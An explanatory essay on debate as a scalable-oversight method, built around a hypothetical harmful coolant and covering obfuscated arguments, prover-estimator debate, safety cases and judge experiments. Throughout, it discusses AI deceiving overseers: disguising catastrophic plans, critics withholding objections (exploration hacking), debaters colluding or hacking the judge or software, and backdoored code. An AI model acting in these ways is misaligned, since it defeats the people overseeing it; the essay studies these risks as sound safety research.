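Nobody knows how large the gap is. If AI systems can already persuade people by the time they can devise catastrophic plans, disguising those plans adds little difficulty, and there may be little or no gap. An AI that expects to be caught could also submit only honest plans until it can disguise a catastrophic one, in which case the gap would pass without any warning. The argument also covers only deliberate disguises. The coolant needs no disguise, because its harm comes from a fact that the AI itself may have overlooked, and a search for clean test results can still select it.

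A plan that only looks good is easier to produce than one that works, so a modestly capable AI that learns to win approval will probably offer many attractive plans that achieve nothing. These plans are mostly harmless, and a panel that checks how approved plans turn out can learn which arguments to distrust. That lesson may not apply to a more capable AI, which could win approval with different kinds of arguments.

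Christiano has suggested that another AI could help here, since recognising a manipulative message should take about as much skill as composing one. If the first AI picks the message most likely to sway the panel, an equally able critic can predict the same effect and warn the panel. Dai asked him how the critic would tell manipulation from an honest argument that happens to be persuasive. The critic sees only the message the first AI chose, not the ones it discarded. Christiano thought the critic would notice after a few rounds that the errors kept pushing in the same direction, but with a single irreversible proposal there may be only one round.

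## How does debate turn an existing objection into a rejected proposal?

In a debate, the human judge doesn't have to find the objection. An AI as able as the one defending the proposal looks for it, and wins only if it convinces the judge. Irving and colleagues describe the simplest version in five steps:

1. Two AIs see a question.
2. Each states its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
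4. A human judge reads the debate and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing".
5. The game is zero-sum, which means that one side's gain is the other's loss, and each AI tries to maximise its chance of winning.

The two AIs can be copies of the same system, so that neither outmatches the other. They choose their own answers and may agree, so nobody has to train an AI to defend a falsehood. Irving and colleagues hope that training ends in a Nash equilibrium, where neither AI can do better by changing only its own strategy, and that both AIs then tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The researchers intend debate mainly as a training method. A trained AI could answer questions without debating, although overseers could still hold a debate about an important proposal.

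### A debate about the coolant

Suppose the panel asks whether to approve the harmful coolant. One AI, the defender, answers yes and the other, the critic, answers no. The debate might go as follows:

1. The critic points out that one compound never breaks down, so by year thirty the soil will hold thirty times the first year's amount, which is enough to kill the bacteria.
2. The defender replies that the compound does break down, because its level fell during the field trial.
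3. The critic answers that rain washed it below the instruments, and that the missing amount is one metre down.
4. The defender denies that there is any at that depth.

The panel now has only one small claim to settle. It orders a soil sample from one metre down, the laboratory finds the compound, and the panel rejects the proposal. When the panel had only the objection and the defender's reply, it approved the coolant because it couldn't check why the levels had fallen. Debate lets the critic answer that reply and keep going until the dispute reaches something the panel can check.

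The defender might now switch to promising that the manufacturer will monitor the soil. Irving and colleagues want a debater who switches arguments to lose, because it has abandoned the one it chose as its best. If monitoring was the better defence, the defender should have opened with it, and the critic would have asked how anyone could remove the compound afterwards. Irving and colleagues also want a debater to lose if one of its points is refuted, even if it made several others. They concede that this may feel unnatural to judges, who might still believe an emotionally powerful point after seeing that a weaker one was misleading.

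A debate can also settle a dispute about a long calculation. Suppose both sides accept that one unit of the compound leaks into the soil each year and none decays, but the defender claims the soil will hold only 12 units after thirty years. The critic asks for the figure at year 15, and the defender says 12 again. The critic then disputes the second fifteen years and asks for the figure halfway through them. After five halvings, the defender is claiming that the soil will hold 12 units at both the start and the end of a single year in which one unit leaks in. The judge only has to add 12 and 1 to see that this is wrong. Twenty halvings are enough to reduce a calculation with a million steps to a single step.

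This method can fail when chance is involved. Suppose that each year, rain has a 50 per cent chance of washing away all of that year's leak. The defender could describe thirty years in which the rain washes away every leak. Each year is believable, but the chance of the whole sequence is about one in a billion. In this case the critic can point to the long run of luck. Irving and colleagues doubt that there is always such a clear sign, and they left the problem open.

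### What the complexity result shows

To study how much a debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, so that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They then compare the questions that H can settle with different kinds of help. If q is the claim that a proposal is catastrophic, the comparison looks like this:

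| Who takes part | Formula | Class | Meaning for a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | H(q) | P | The judge sees the danger unaided. |
| The judge and one adviser | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | There is an objection that convinces the judge. |
| Two debaters, one statement each | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | There is an objection that convinces the judge whatever the reply. |
| Two debaters, many statements | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE | There is an objection for which the critic can answer every reply, every reply to that answer, and so on. |

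PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe it is larger than NP. One question in PSPACE is which player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. An amateur can't tell whether a professional's opening move is good, but can watch two professionals finish the game from there and count the score.

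If a debate has twenty turns, with ten possible statements at each turn, there are 10²⁰ possible debates. The right verdict depends on all of them, but the judge needs to read only one, because perfect debaters always choose the statements that most help their side.

In this idealised setting, an objection that exists is also one that somebody finds, since the debaters have unlimited computing power. Good proposals are safe too. If q is false, the defender has a winning reply to every objection. That would give overseers almost everything they want from the objection hypothesis, but it relies on several assumptions:

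- Both debaters play perfectly.
- The judge applies the rule H without mistakes, and can check any evidence the debaters reveal.
- The debate is long enough to reach something the judge can check.
- Winning the game coincides with being right.

The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy when the judge is a person. The theorem is that for any question in PSPACE, one can choose a judge for whom perfect play gives the right answer. But a human overseer's judgement is not an algorithm chosen to suit the question. Irving and colleagues call the results "analogies only" and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

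Training may not produce near-perfect play. Both AIs might learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. One of them could then start lying again and win for a while. Even well-trained debaters may not be able to find the faulty step in an obfuscated argument.

### How good the judge has to be

Irving and colleagues infer from the complexity result that, above some level of judging ability, debate is limited mainly by the AIs' ability. They don't know whether people reach that level. One reason for doubt is belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by how plausible its conclusion seems rather than by whether its logic is sound. If the defender opens with something false that the panel already believes, the critic may be unable to change the panel's mind.

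Using more judges helps only if they are right more often than not. If 101 judges each have an independent 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If a shared prejudice lowers each judge's chance to 40 per cent, the majority is right only about 2 per cent of the time. Irving and colleagues also suggest training judges, giving more weight to those who do well on independent tests, and avoiding questions that people judge badly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a list of open problems in this area that draws on a 2019 paper by Irving and Askell.

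Judges also have to follow the debate as a whole. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can keep only three in mind at a time. Three is enough in theory, just as an amateur can check a game of Go move by move and then count the score, but they suspect people would make more mistakes judging this way.

Occasional random mistakes are less serious than systematic ones, which a debater can learn to exploit. As Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, point out, evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in scalable oversight. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a rule that could tolerate some of these errors even if nobody knows where they are. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob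 argues that it is false. Bob may mark a set of questions R, provided that

Pr(x is in R) ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from μ.

Bob can replace the judge's answer to any marked question with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that would still succeed with that many wrong answers.

Suppose Alice is defending the harmful coolant, and the panel wrongly believes that falling readings always mean decay. Bob can overrule the panel on that point, and Alice's defence then fails. But Bob could also overrule the panel about the half-life that makes the second coolant harmless. That coolant would pass only if Alice had other good arguments that Bob couldn't also block. The rule therefore makes missed catastrophes less likely but false alarms more likely.

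A reader commenting on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* worried that this cost could be very high. If the question is whether a particular computer program ever stops, the programs related to it are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob might be able to overrule every answer that matters. The reader wasn't sure how relevant the comparison was. Bob might also be able to overrule every answer that matters about a coolant, since very few of the questions people can answer relate to it.

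Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε when there are often no correct answers to compare with the judge's. Irving replied that the judge's answers can sometimes be compared with those of larger, more expert teams who take more time. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the debates stopped being useful and then lower it a little. He admitted that this would set ε based on competitiveness rather than safety.

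The choice of μ is just as important. A panel might be wrong about only one in 1,000 of the questions it normally meets, but debaters who want to win can steer towards those questions. The panel could then be wrong about most of the questions it is asked. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer most of them correctly.

Bob would also need a practical way to mark questions, since a full list would be too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate and asking it about each question as it comes up. Developers could test Cliff on random questions to check that it doesn't mark too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid that.

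### What a developer would have to prove

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. They imagine a slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The AI works for perhaps twelve hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. The safety case makes four claims:

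1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. When they play that well, the AI is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training while the AI is in use keeps its error rate below a set limit.
4. At that error rate, the AI cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim could be false even if training seems to have finished. A critic that wanted a dangerous kind of proposal to succeed could avoid ever making the best objection to it, so training would never reinforce that objection. Researchers call this exploration hacking. The judge would then never hear an understandable objection that the critic could have found. Buhl and colleagues therefore require an "exploration guarantee", evidence that the AI isn't passing up large rewards, but they don't know how to obtain one. One idea is to keep training one debater while leaving its opponent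 unchanged. If the opponent's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back.

The second claim depends on what Buhl and colleagues call good human input, which means that the judges, or the AI models that imitate them to save time, must reward correct answers reliably enough. Random errors should average out during training, but systematic ones won't. Buhl and colleagues expect meeting this requirement to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They make it easier by excluding questions that involve value judgements, which excludes proposals such as a permanent AI government.

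Even an unbiased judge can fail to notice a trick spread over several parts of an argument. In the coolant debate, "breaks down" might mean "becomes harmless" in one place and "turns into another compound" in another. Each use may look correct to a judge who sees only the last small claim. Some versions of debate penalise this kind of inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate, the version Buhl and colleagues had in mind, does not.

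They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". It still depends on unsolved research problems, and even if those were solved, it would apply only in low-stakes settings.

### Why a low error rate is not enough

Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake, where ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause and k is the number of decisions the AI makes before developers retrain it. If a bad decision costs at most £10,000 and developers retrain the AI after every 100 decisions, they can lose at most £1 million before they correct it. With a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system grows no faster than ρk√T over T decisions. Four times as many decisions only double this limit, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls. But if one decision can kill everyone, ρ is everything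 at stake, and retraining afterwards can't make ρk small.

An error rate is an average, so it can be very low even if the only error is catastrophic. Suppose a developer proves that an AI and its judge reach the wrong verdict on fewer than 0.1 per cent of proposals, and that one proposal in a set of 10,000 is catastrophic. If the AI and judge approve that one and judge the other 9,999 correctly, their error rate is 0.01 per cent, a tenth of the limit the developer proved.

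The safety case avoids this problem only because sabotaging the research should take many bad actions. If the AI takes 1,000 actions in a run and 0.1 per cent of them are bad, it takes one bad action on average, so sabotage that needs at least twenty will almost certainly fail. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as possible, because a scheming AI might misbehave only where the judge can't catch it. They reset the datacentre between runs so that errors don't add up.

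Buhl and colleagues have two hopes for high-stakes settings. The first is that developers could debate many candidate actions before any of them takes effect, which might reduce the expected loss but would not remove the problem. The second is that people may be less likely to make a mistake the more serious it is, which would make the error rate less worrying than it looks. This second hope is close to the objection hypothesis, because it implies that the worst proposals are the easiest to recognise as bad with help. Buhl and colleagues call it plausible but don't offer evidence for it.

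*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares three authors with the sketch, gives a reason to expect the opposite. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training pressure concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They also expect AI systems to make more similar mistakes than people do, because the systems share data, training methods and sometimes the same network. That weakens one of the sketch's safeguards, which is to debate each research paper several times and use it only if it passes every time. Debaters with the same training may miss the same flaw every time. They warn that debate may not work because it has no good way of combining correlated evidence.

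### Could the debaters manipulate the judge or collude?

A reader of Shah's exchange with Yudkowsky raised a more basic objection. Debaters that plan ahead to win will probably think of escaping from their computer and hacking the judge or each other, while debaters that don't plan ahead won't be capable enough to do anything that could save the world. The reader later called this a false choice, because an AI might try to win while respecting the spirit of the rules, but still thought it more than 50 per cent likely that straightforward debate training would produce an AI with destructive motives.

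Shah replied that people achieve a lot without considering every possible strategy, and that AI might do the same. Bensinger thought this was only a difference of degree, since both kinds of AI search for strategies and one searches more widely. Shah agreed, but found it plausible that AIs would improve more by searching a limited range of plans efficiently than by widening the range. He stressed that he wasn't predicting this, only saying that current knowledge doesn't rule it out. Another reader answered that a human who searches this way can't do anything powerful enough to save the world, so an AI that could would have to search harder. Shah put the chance of disaster in his own scenario at perhaps 30 per cent, but called that number very unstable. None of them had evidence from systems of the relevant ability.

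Irving and colleagues recommend short statements to protect the judge from manipulation. They think one sentence is unlikely to take over a person's mind, and if an AI needs several, its opponent can warn the judge between them. But the warning may come too late if the first successful attempt sets the AI free.

The zero-sum reward is meant to prevent collusion. If the defender wins, the critic loses, so no secret agreement can give both a better score. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both sides for honesty but decided this would be worse, because the AIs could then agree on the same lie. They also suggest letting each AI see the other's internal activity. This would make deliberate lies easy to discover, but it might still be hard to convince a human that they are false.

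These protections work only while the AIs care mainly about their scores. If both want the harmful coolant approved, the critic may be willing to lose. The AIs could also hack the debate software so that both always win. Shah worried that an AI might notice it was playing against itself and refuse to compete, though he wasn't sure this made sense. Buhl and colleagues add that an AI model standing in for the human judge could collude with the debaters. They also consider that copies of one system might coordinate without exchanging messages, by each working out what the others would do.

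Yudkowsky asked what would happen if somebody prevented the AIs from coordinating, and each then told its humans that the other's plan was murderous. Shah answered that if training had worked perfectly, people could use debate to follow a good plan's justification to the end. Yudkowsky didn't believe the scheme would get that far. A cautious judge who couldn't tell which accusation was true could reject both plans. That would be safe if both were murderous, but if one wasn't, the judge would have rejected it by mistake.

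## What if the objection exists but no one can find it?

The objection hypothesis can be true of a product that people keep approving for decades. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use as coolants around 1930, and later as propellants in spray cans. A layperson can follow the objection to them. CFCs don't break down near the ground, so they drift upwards until strong sunlight splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, a gas that protects people from cancer-causing radiation. According to UCI News, F. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, discovered this in 1973. They published it in 1974, about 44 years after CFCs came into use.

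Some of the necessary knowledge dated from 1930, when Sydney Chapman published a theory of ozone in the upper atmosphere. But nobody knew where the CFCs went. In 1971 the British scientist James Lovelock measured one of them in air samples from a voyage between England and Antarctica, as Rowland (1995) described in his Nobel lecture. According to Physics Today (1995), Lovelock showed that roughly all the CFCs ever made were still in the air. That finding is the first half of the objection, but Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved* quotes his 1973 paper as saying that the compounds posed "no conceivable hazard", since they seemed unable to react with anything.

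According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' research profile of Rowland, he heard about the measurements in January 1972, at a workshop meant to bring chemists and meteorologists together. In a short account from 1987, he says that in 1973 he proposed a study of what becomes of the gas, and that the work began when Molina joined him that year.

Most of the delay therefore came before anybody asked where CFCs end up. Once Rowland asked, finding the answer took about a year. That is encouraging for the use of AI critics, which could raise the same question about every new compound, but even a year is far longer than the coolant panel's three weeks. The comparison is imperfect because no panel reviewed CFCs with a critic's help, and governments could still restrict the gases after the discovery.

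### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Asking the right question does not help if the answer is one false step in a very long argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that this had happened in debates between people. The debaters argued about physics problems, such as the motion of a ball on a string, in front of judges who knew less physics. Barnes and Christiano kept changing the rules to stop dishonest tactics. For example, when debaters exploited words with two meanings, the researchers let their opponents cross-examine them about what they had meant.

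Barnes and Christiano found no debate rule that stopped a tactic they call an obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer, and the honest debater would know that it contained an error but be unable to find it. The dishonest debater wouldn't know where the error was either.

They give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim F. The debater picks some other claim A that seems equally likely to be true or false, and asserts two things:

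1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Because F is false, exactly one of these statements is false. If A is true, the second is false. If A is false, the first is false, and the second counts as true by the rules of logic. The debater then defends each statement in the same way, using a new claim each time, which produces four statements, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and the false one is equally likely to be any of them.

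Barnes and Christiano also give an example with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test can show that the number has smaller factors, but no known method finds them quickly on an ordinary computer. The dishonest debater claims that it has none. Only possible factors up to the number's square root need to be considered, so the dishonest debater picks a number X in that range and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If the honest debater could always tell, they could find a factor by halving the range about a thousand times.

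Halving worked in the coolant debate because the critic knew which half of the calculation was wrong. Without that knowledge, the critic can only guess. If one step in 1,000 is false and all the steps look alike, a guess is right 0.1 per cent of the time. A judge who checks 20 steps at random finds the false one 2 per cent of the time, and would have to check 500 for an even chance of finding it.

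Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example itself would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to name one proves little. In the physics debates, they saw no similar warning sign that a judge could use. Their evidence is informal, though, and comes from a small group of researchers and contractors. The team told a reader that it had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

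### Why "there must be an error somewhere" is not enough

A critic who can't find the false step could still tell the judge that there must be one, but a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument of the same length. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, one AI that vouches for it and another that doubts it. Checking a step is unlikely to help the judge distinguish the two cases, because the step will almost certainly be correct even if the argument is unsound.

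Suppose that half of the 1,000-step arguments that reach a panel are sound and the other half contain one false step. The panel checks 20 steps of one argument and finds them all correct. This lowers the chance that the argument is flawed only from 50 per cent to about 49.5 per cent. If the panel accepts "there must be an error somewhere" as an objection, it will have to reject every proposal that needs a long justification, so this objection doesn't satisfy the objection hypothesis. "Step 613 is false" would be a valid objection, since the panel could check it, but nobody knows which step is false.

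Honest debaters can't always avoid the problem by being brief. An expert may know the answer from an intuition built by solving many similar problems. To convince a layperson, the expert has to replace that intuition with steps the layperson can check, and there may be a great many. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest physics arguments, and each had about 30 claims when it was less than half complete. To side with the honest debater on a single claim, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable.

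Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can rely on a long argument if it is either short enough for the debaters to search for a flaw or robust enough that a few errors would not matter. If an argument of 1,000 steps fails only when at least 100 of them are false, 20 random checks will expose a failed argument about 88 per cent of the time. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified in either way.

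This also weakens the hopes that Irving and colleagues drew from their complexity result, which assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano argue that if debaters have only feasible computing power, debate can establish only conclusions in a class called MA. These are roughly the conclusions that have a proof short enough to write out in full and check with some help from random sampling.

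### Letting the critic state odds

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the false step. The critic only has to state how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and loses points if the odds are wrong. The prover, Alice, defends an answer, and the estimator, Bob, plays the critic:

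1. Alice gives her answer, for example that the coolant is safe. Bob states the probability that the coolant is safe.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She also splits the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the two repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
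5. When the claim is small enough, a human judge decides whether it is true.

At each stage, Alice's reward is proportional to

a × (z − p).

Here p is Bob's probability for the current claim, and a is 1 if Alice said p was too low, −1 if she said it was too high and 0 if she said it was about right. In the last round, z is 1 if the human judges the claim true and 0 if not. In earlier rounds, a random draw based on Bob's newest estimates decides z, so Bob loses points if he contradicts himself in the direction Alice predicted. Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's. Later rounds count for more, so the human verdict can outweigh all the earlier rounds. Alice also gets a small opening reward if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer.

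Suppose Alice defends the harmful coolant with ten claims, splits each into ten, then splits each of those into ten. One of the 1,000 final steps is false, and neither AI knows which. Bob says the coolant is almost certainly unsafe. He gives each of the ten claims a 90 per cent chance of being true, each of the next hundred 99 per cent, and each of the 1,000 steps 99.9 per cent. If Alice calls the last figure too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, so on average she gains nothing. She also misses the opening reward, which she would have won by admitting the coolant is unsafe.

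If the coolant were harmless and all 1,000 steps true, Bob could lie by giving the same figures. Alice would then gain 0.001 every time. Bob would lose points for his doubts, but very few, because he can deny the conclusion outright while being only slightly wrong about each step.

### What the proof requires

To limit this kind of lie, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require arguments to be stable. Suppose each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, however the errors are related. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

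Pr(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε.

In their example, two thirds of studies find a drug effective. With 600 studies, 400 favour the drug, and critics would have to overturn 100 of them to remove its majority. Each favourable study would need a 25 per cent chance of being overturned for the majority to disappear every time, so ρ is 4. By contrast, if all ten claims in the coolant argument have to be true, a 10 per cent chance of error in each can be enough to make the conclusion false every time, so ρ is 10.

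The main theorem has two parts. In the formulas below, d is the number of times Alice splits a claim, and η is a margin Bob can reduce by computing more.

| Case | What the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|
| Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim correctly and has a stable argument | Her expected reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. |
| Alice uses any strategy, honest or not | Some Bob of comparable ability holds her average reward to Pr(Alice is right)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. |

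Alice therefore does best by being right. The second guarantee doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument for a harmful coolant still earns her nothing. But if Alice can find only unstable arguments for a good proposal, the protocol rejects it, which is a false alarm.

Stability also determines how many debates training requires. The AIs need on the order of ρᵈ debates before they learn much from the rewards. With three rounds of splitting, that is 64 debates if ρ is 4, but 1,000 if ρ is 10. In the second case, debate takes at least as much work as checking every step. Mathematical proofs tend to be like this, because one false step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using software to check the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the rest.

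The guarantee about Bob also has limits. The bound on his computing includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 when Alice splits a claim into two and about a billion when she splits it into ten, so she has to keep her splits small. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing him requires the true answers. Developers won't have these, so they would have to hope that training produces him. The guarantees also cover only averages over many questions, so they don't rule out a single disastrous approval.

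The current version of the paper, from July 2026, corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The original definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Three outside researchers, who have since joined as co-authors, found and fixed the mistake, which the original authors had missed in their long argument. The work is still theoretical, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to future experiments to test whether language models can learn to debate this way.

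In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary for other researchers, Barnes praised the mathematics but said that the protocol does not solve the examples she and Christiano had published. A judge can avoid approving obfuscated arguments by ignoring every argument that might be one, but in her view the hard part is accepting the sound arguments that look the same. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence, which would make an argument more stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving agree that independent evidence helps, but ask whether a human judge could tell that three pieces of evidence are independent. The protocol's usefulness depends on how often good proposals have stable arguments, which is still unknown.

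### Does the AI know what is wrong with its plan?

An AI that designs a harmful plan on purpose has presumably worked out how the harm comes about. Barnes and Christiano rely on this, since they want to prevent harm from AI systems with bad aims, not from incompetent ones. Such an AI knows what its plan will do and that people won't like it, so overseers who knew everything it knows could foresee the harm too. An equally able critic should then be able to find the objection, because the planner has already done the difficult work.

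Equal ability does not guarantee that a checker can find a flaw. A planner could write software with a back door that opens to a secret password. An identical copy that sees only the software might be unable to find the back door, just as it couldn't recover two large primes from their product. When a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving answered that the two should be similar systems and that Bob should be able to see Alice's thoughts or the information she is using. He accepted that the protection fails if Alice is a stronger model or a very different one.

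A planner could also intend harm without knowing which flaw would cause it. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a programmer who puts all the code for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the programmer may not know where they are. An AI that wanted a security hole could submit code like that and avoid looking for one. A copy of the AI would also expect the code to be unsafe but would have no specific hole to show the judge.

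Christiano defended the idea of an equally informed critic in a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour, published by Alfour's company Conjecture. In Christiano's simplified scheme, a planning AI and a supervisor AI are two parts of the same network and learn from the same data. Training rewards the planner for plans that people rate highly with the supervisor's help, and it rewards the supervisor for accurate answers about what plans will do. The aim is for the supervisor's answers to be at least as accurate as the planner's beliefs.

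Alfour proposed a way this could fail. Suppose people and the supervisor can judge the effects of plans up to a day ahead, and the planner learns to avoid plans that turn out badly within that time. The planner then becomes able to plan years ahead and recommends a plan that is fine for a day but disastrous later, which people and the supervisor approve. Christiano asked how the planner could learn to foresee events years away when nobody had tested it on plans of that length. Whatever the answer was, he expected the supervisor to benefit in the same way. Alfour suggested that the planner might learn new methods by experimenting in the world, but Christiano pointed out that the supervisor would see the same results.

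Alfour's other argument, which was harder to dismiss, was that an AI that keeps notes, uses tools and works with other programs becomes part of a larger system that may do things the AI doesn't foresee. Christiano agreed that even an AI with the equivalent of pencil and paper could in principle end up "deliberately and creatively disempowering everyone" without representing that fact anywhere inside itself. Giving the supervisor access to everything the planner knows would not help, since the planner wouldn't know either. Christiano thought this problem was less urgent because he expected AI systems to understand it better than people do by the time it became severe, so he wanted to concentrate on making those systems trustworthy first. Alfour thought it could become severe very quickly. They ran out of time before settling this, and neither had evidence about how soon such systems would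 appear.

The harmful coolant could be either kind of case. If the AI designed the compound to build up in the soil, a critic that can see its working can point the panel to page 212 and explain what happens by year thirty. If the AI overlooked the build-up, a copy of it probably did too. Somebody then has to investigate where the compound goes, as Rowland and Molina did, and may not find out before the panel's three weeks are over. An AI that meant no harm could at least help with that investigation, and would have no reason to argue against a delay.

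## What do experiments with assisted judges show?

Researchers test whether help makes judges more accurate by asking them questions they can't answer alone but whose answers are already known. The judge listens to one or more advisers who know more, at least one of whom may be arguing for a wrong answer. The researchers then compare the judge's verdict with the known answer. A right verdict usually means that somebody found a good argument and the judge understood and believed it. If the verdict is wrong, at least one of these steps failed, but only a few experiments show which.

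### Questions about a story the judge has not read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had judges answer questions on science-fiction stories, each about 28,000 characters long. For each question, two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers, one right and one wrong. The judge had not read the story and saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal, which software marked as genuine. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debating team, served as both debaters and judges.

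For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after questioning a single adviser, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers estimated that even a perfect method would reach only about 92.5 per cent, because some questions were ambiguous. On average, the debaters revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story.

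Michael and colleagues also worked out what caused the judges' roughly 25 mistakes. Some mistakes had several causes. In 46 per cent of the mistakes, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story. In 38 per cent, the honest debater made a clear argument and the judge missed it. In 29 per cent, the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition the judge already had. In a quarter, the judge stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a lie. Requiring one more round would be an easy remedy for this last problem.

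When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer helped. Judges were right 78 per cent of the time after a debate and 80 per cent after hearing one adviser. GPT-4 was so bad at lying that judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87 per cent) than for the right one (74 per cent). Skilled human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time.

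In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. Their human judges were right 60 per cent of the time with no adviser, 78 per cent with one and 88 per cent after a debate. For AI judges the figures were 48, 54 and 76 per cent. The researchers then made the debaters and advisers more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. Greater persuasiveness helped debaters more when they argued for the right answer than for the wrong one, which supports Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

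Comparing debate with a single adviser may make debate look better than it is. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge in this research believed the single adviser about 90 per cent of the time. A judge who believes honest and dishonest advisers equally often will be right only half the time, however good the adviser's arguments are. The speaker's team therefore trained a judge with more realistic confidence, and trained debaters to win debates decided by that judge. In that follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), debate was still the only method in which stronger AI advisers clearly made the judge more accurate.

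In all these experiments the judge lacked a text, and anyone who read it could probably have answered the question. The coolant panel, by contrast, has all 400 pages of the dossier, but nobody on the panel thinks to ask what happens in year thirty.

### When the judge can see everything

Debate helps less when the judge can see all the evidence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage on story questions shrinks if the judge can read the story, which suggests that part of the benefit came from retrieving evidence. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested weak AI judges on mathematics, coding and logic in 2024. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They say that debate without hidden information was little better than letting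 the judge answer alone, and that it could lower accuracy when the judge was the same model as the debaters or a much weaker one.

Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions under which a critic does help. One AI wrote a computer program or solved a visual puzzle, and a critic gave its reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the answer. A weaker AI judge, which could see the problem and the answer, then decided whether the answer was right. For comparison, the judge also made decisions after hearing only from the AI that had written the answer. The researchers tested five pairings of a stronger and a weaker model and scored the judges with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to right and wrong answers.

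The critic raised the judge's score in three pairings, by about 14 to 16 points with the main instructions, and made no measurable difference in the other two. In one of the three pairings that improved, the judge could solve only one puzzle in eight by itself, while the stronger model could solve five in eight. The improvement came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points, while rejecting about as many right answers as before. This fits the objection hypothesis, which requires that objections lead judges to reject more bad answers without also rejecting more good ones.

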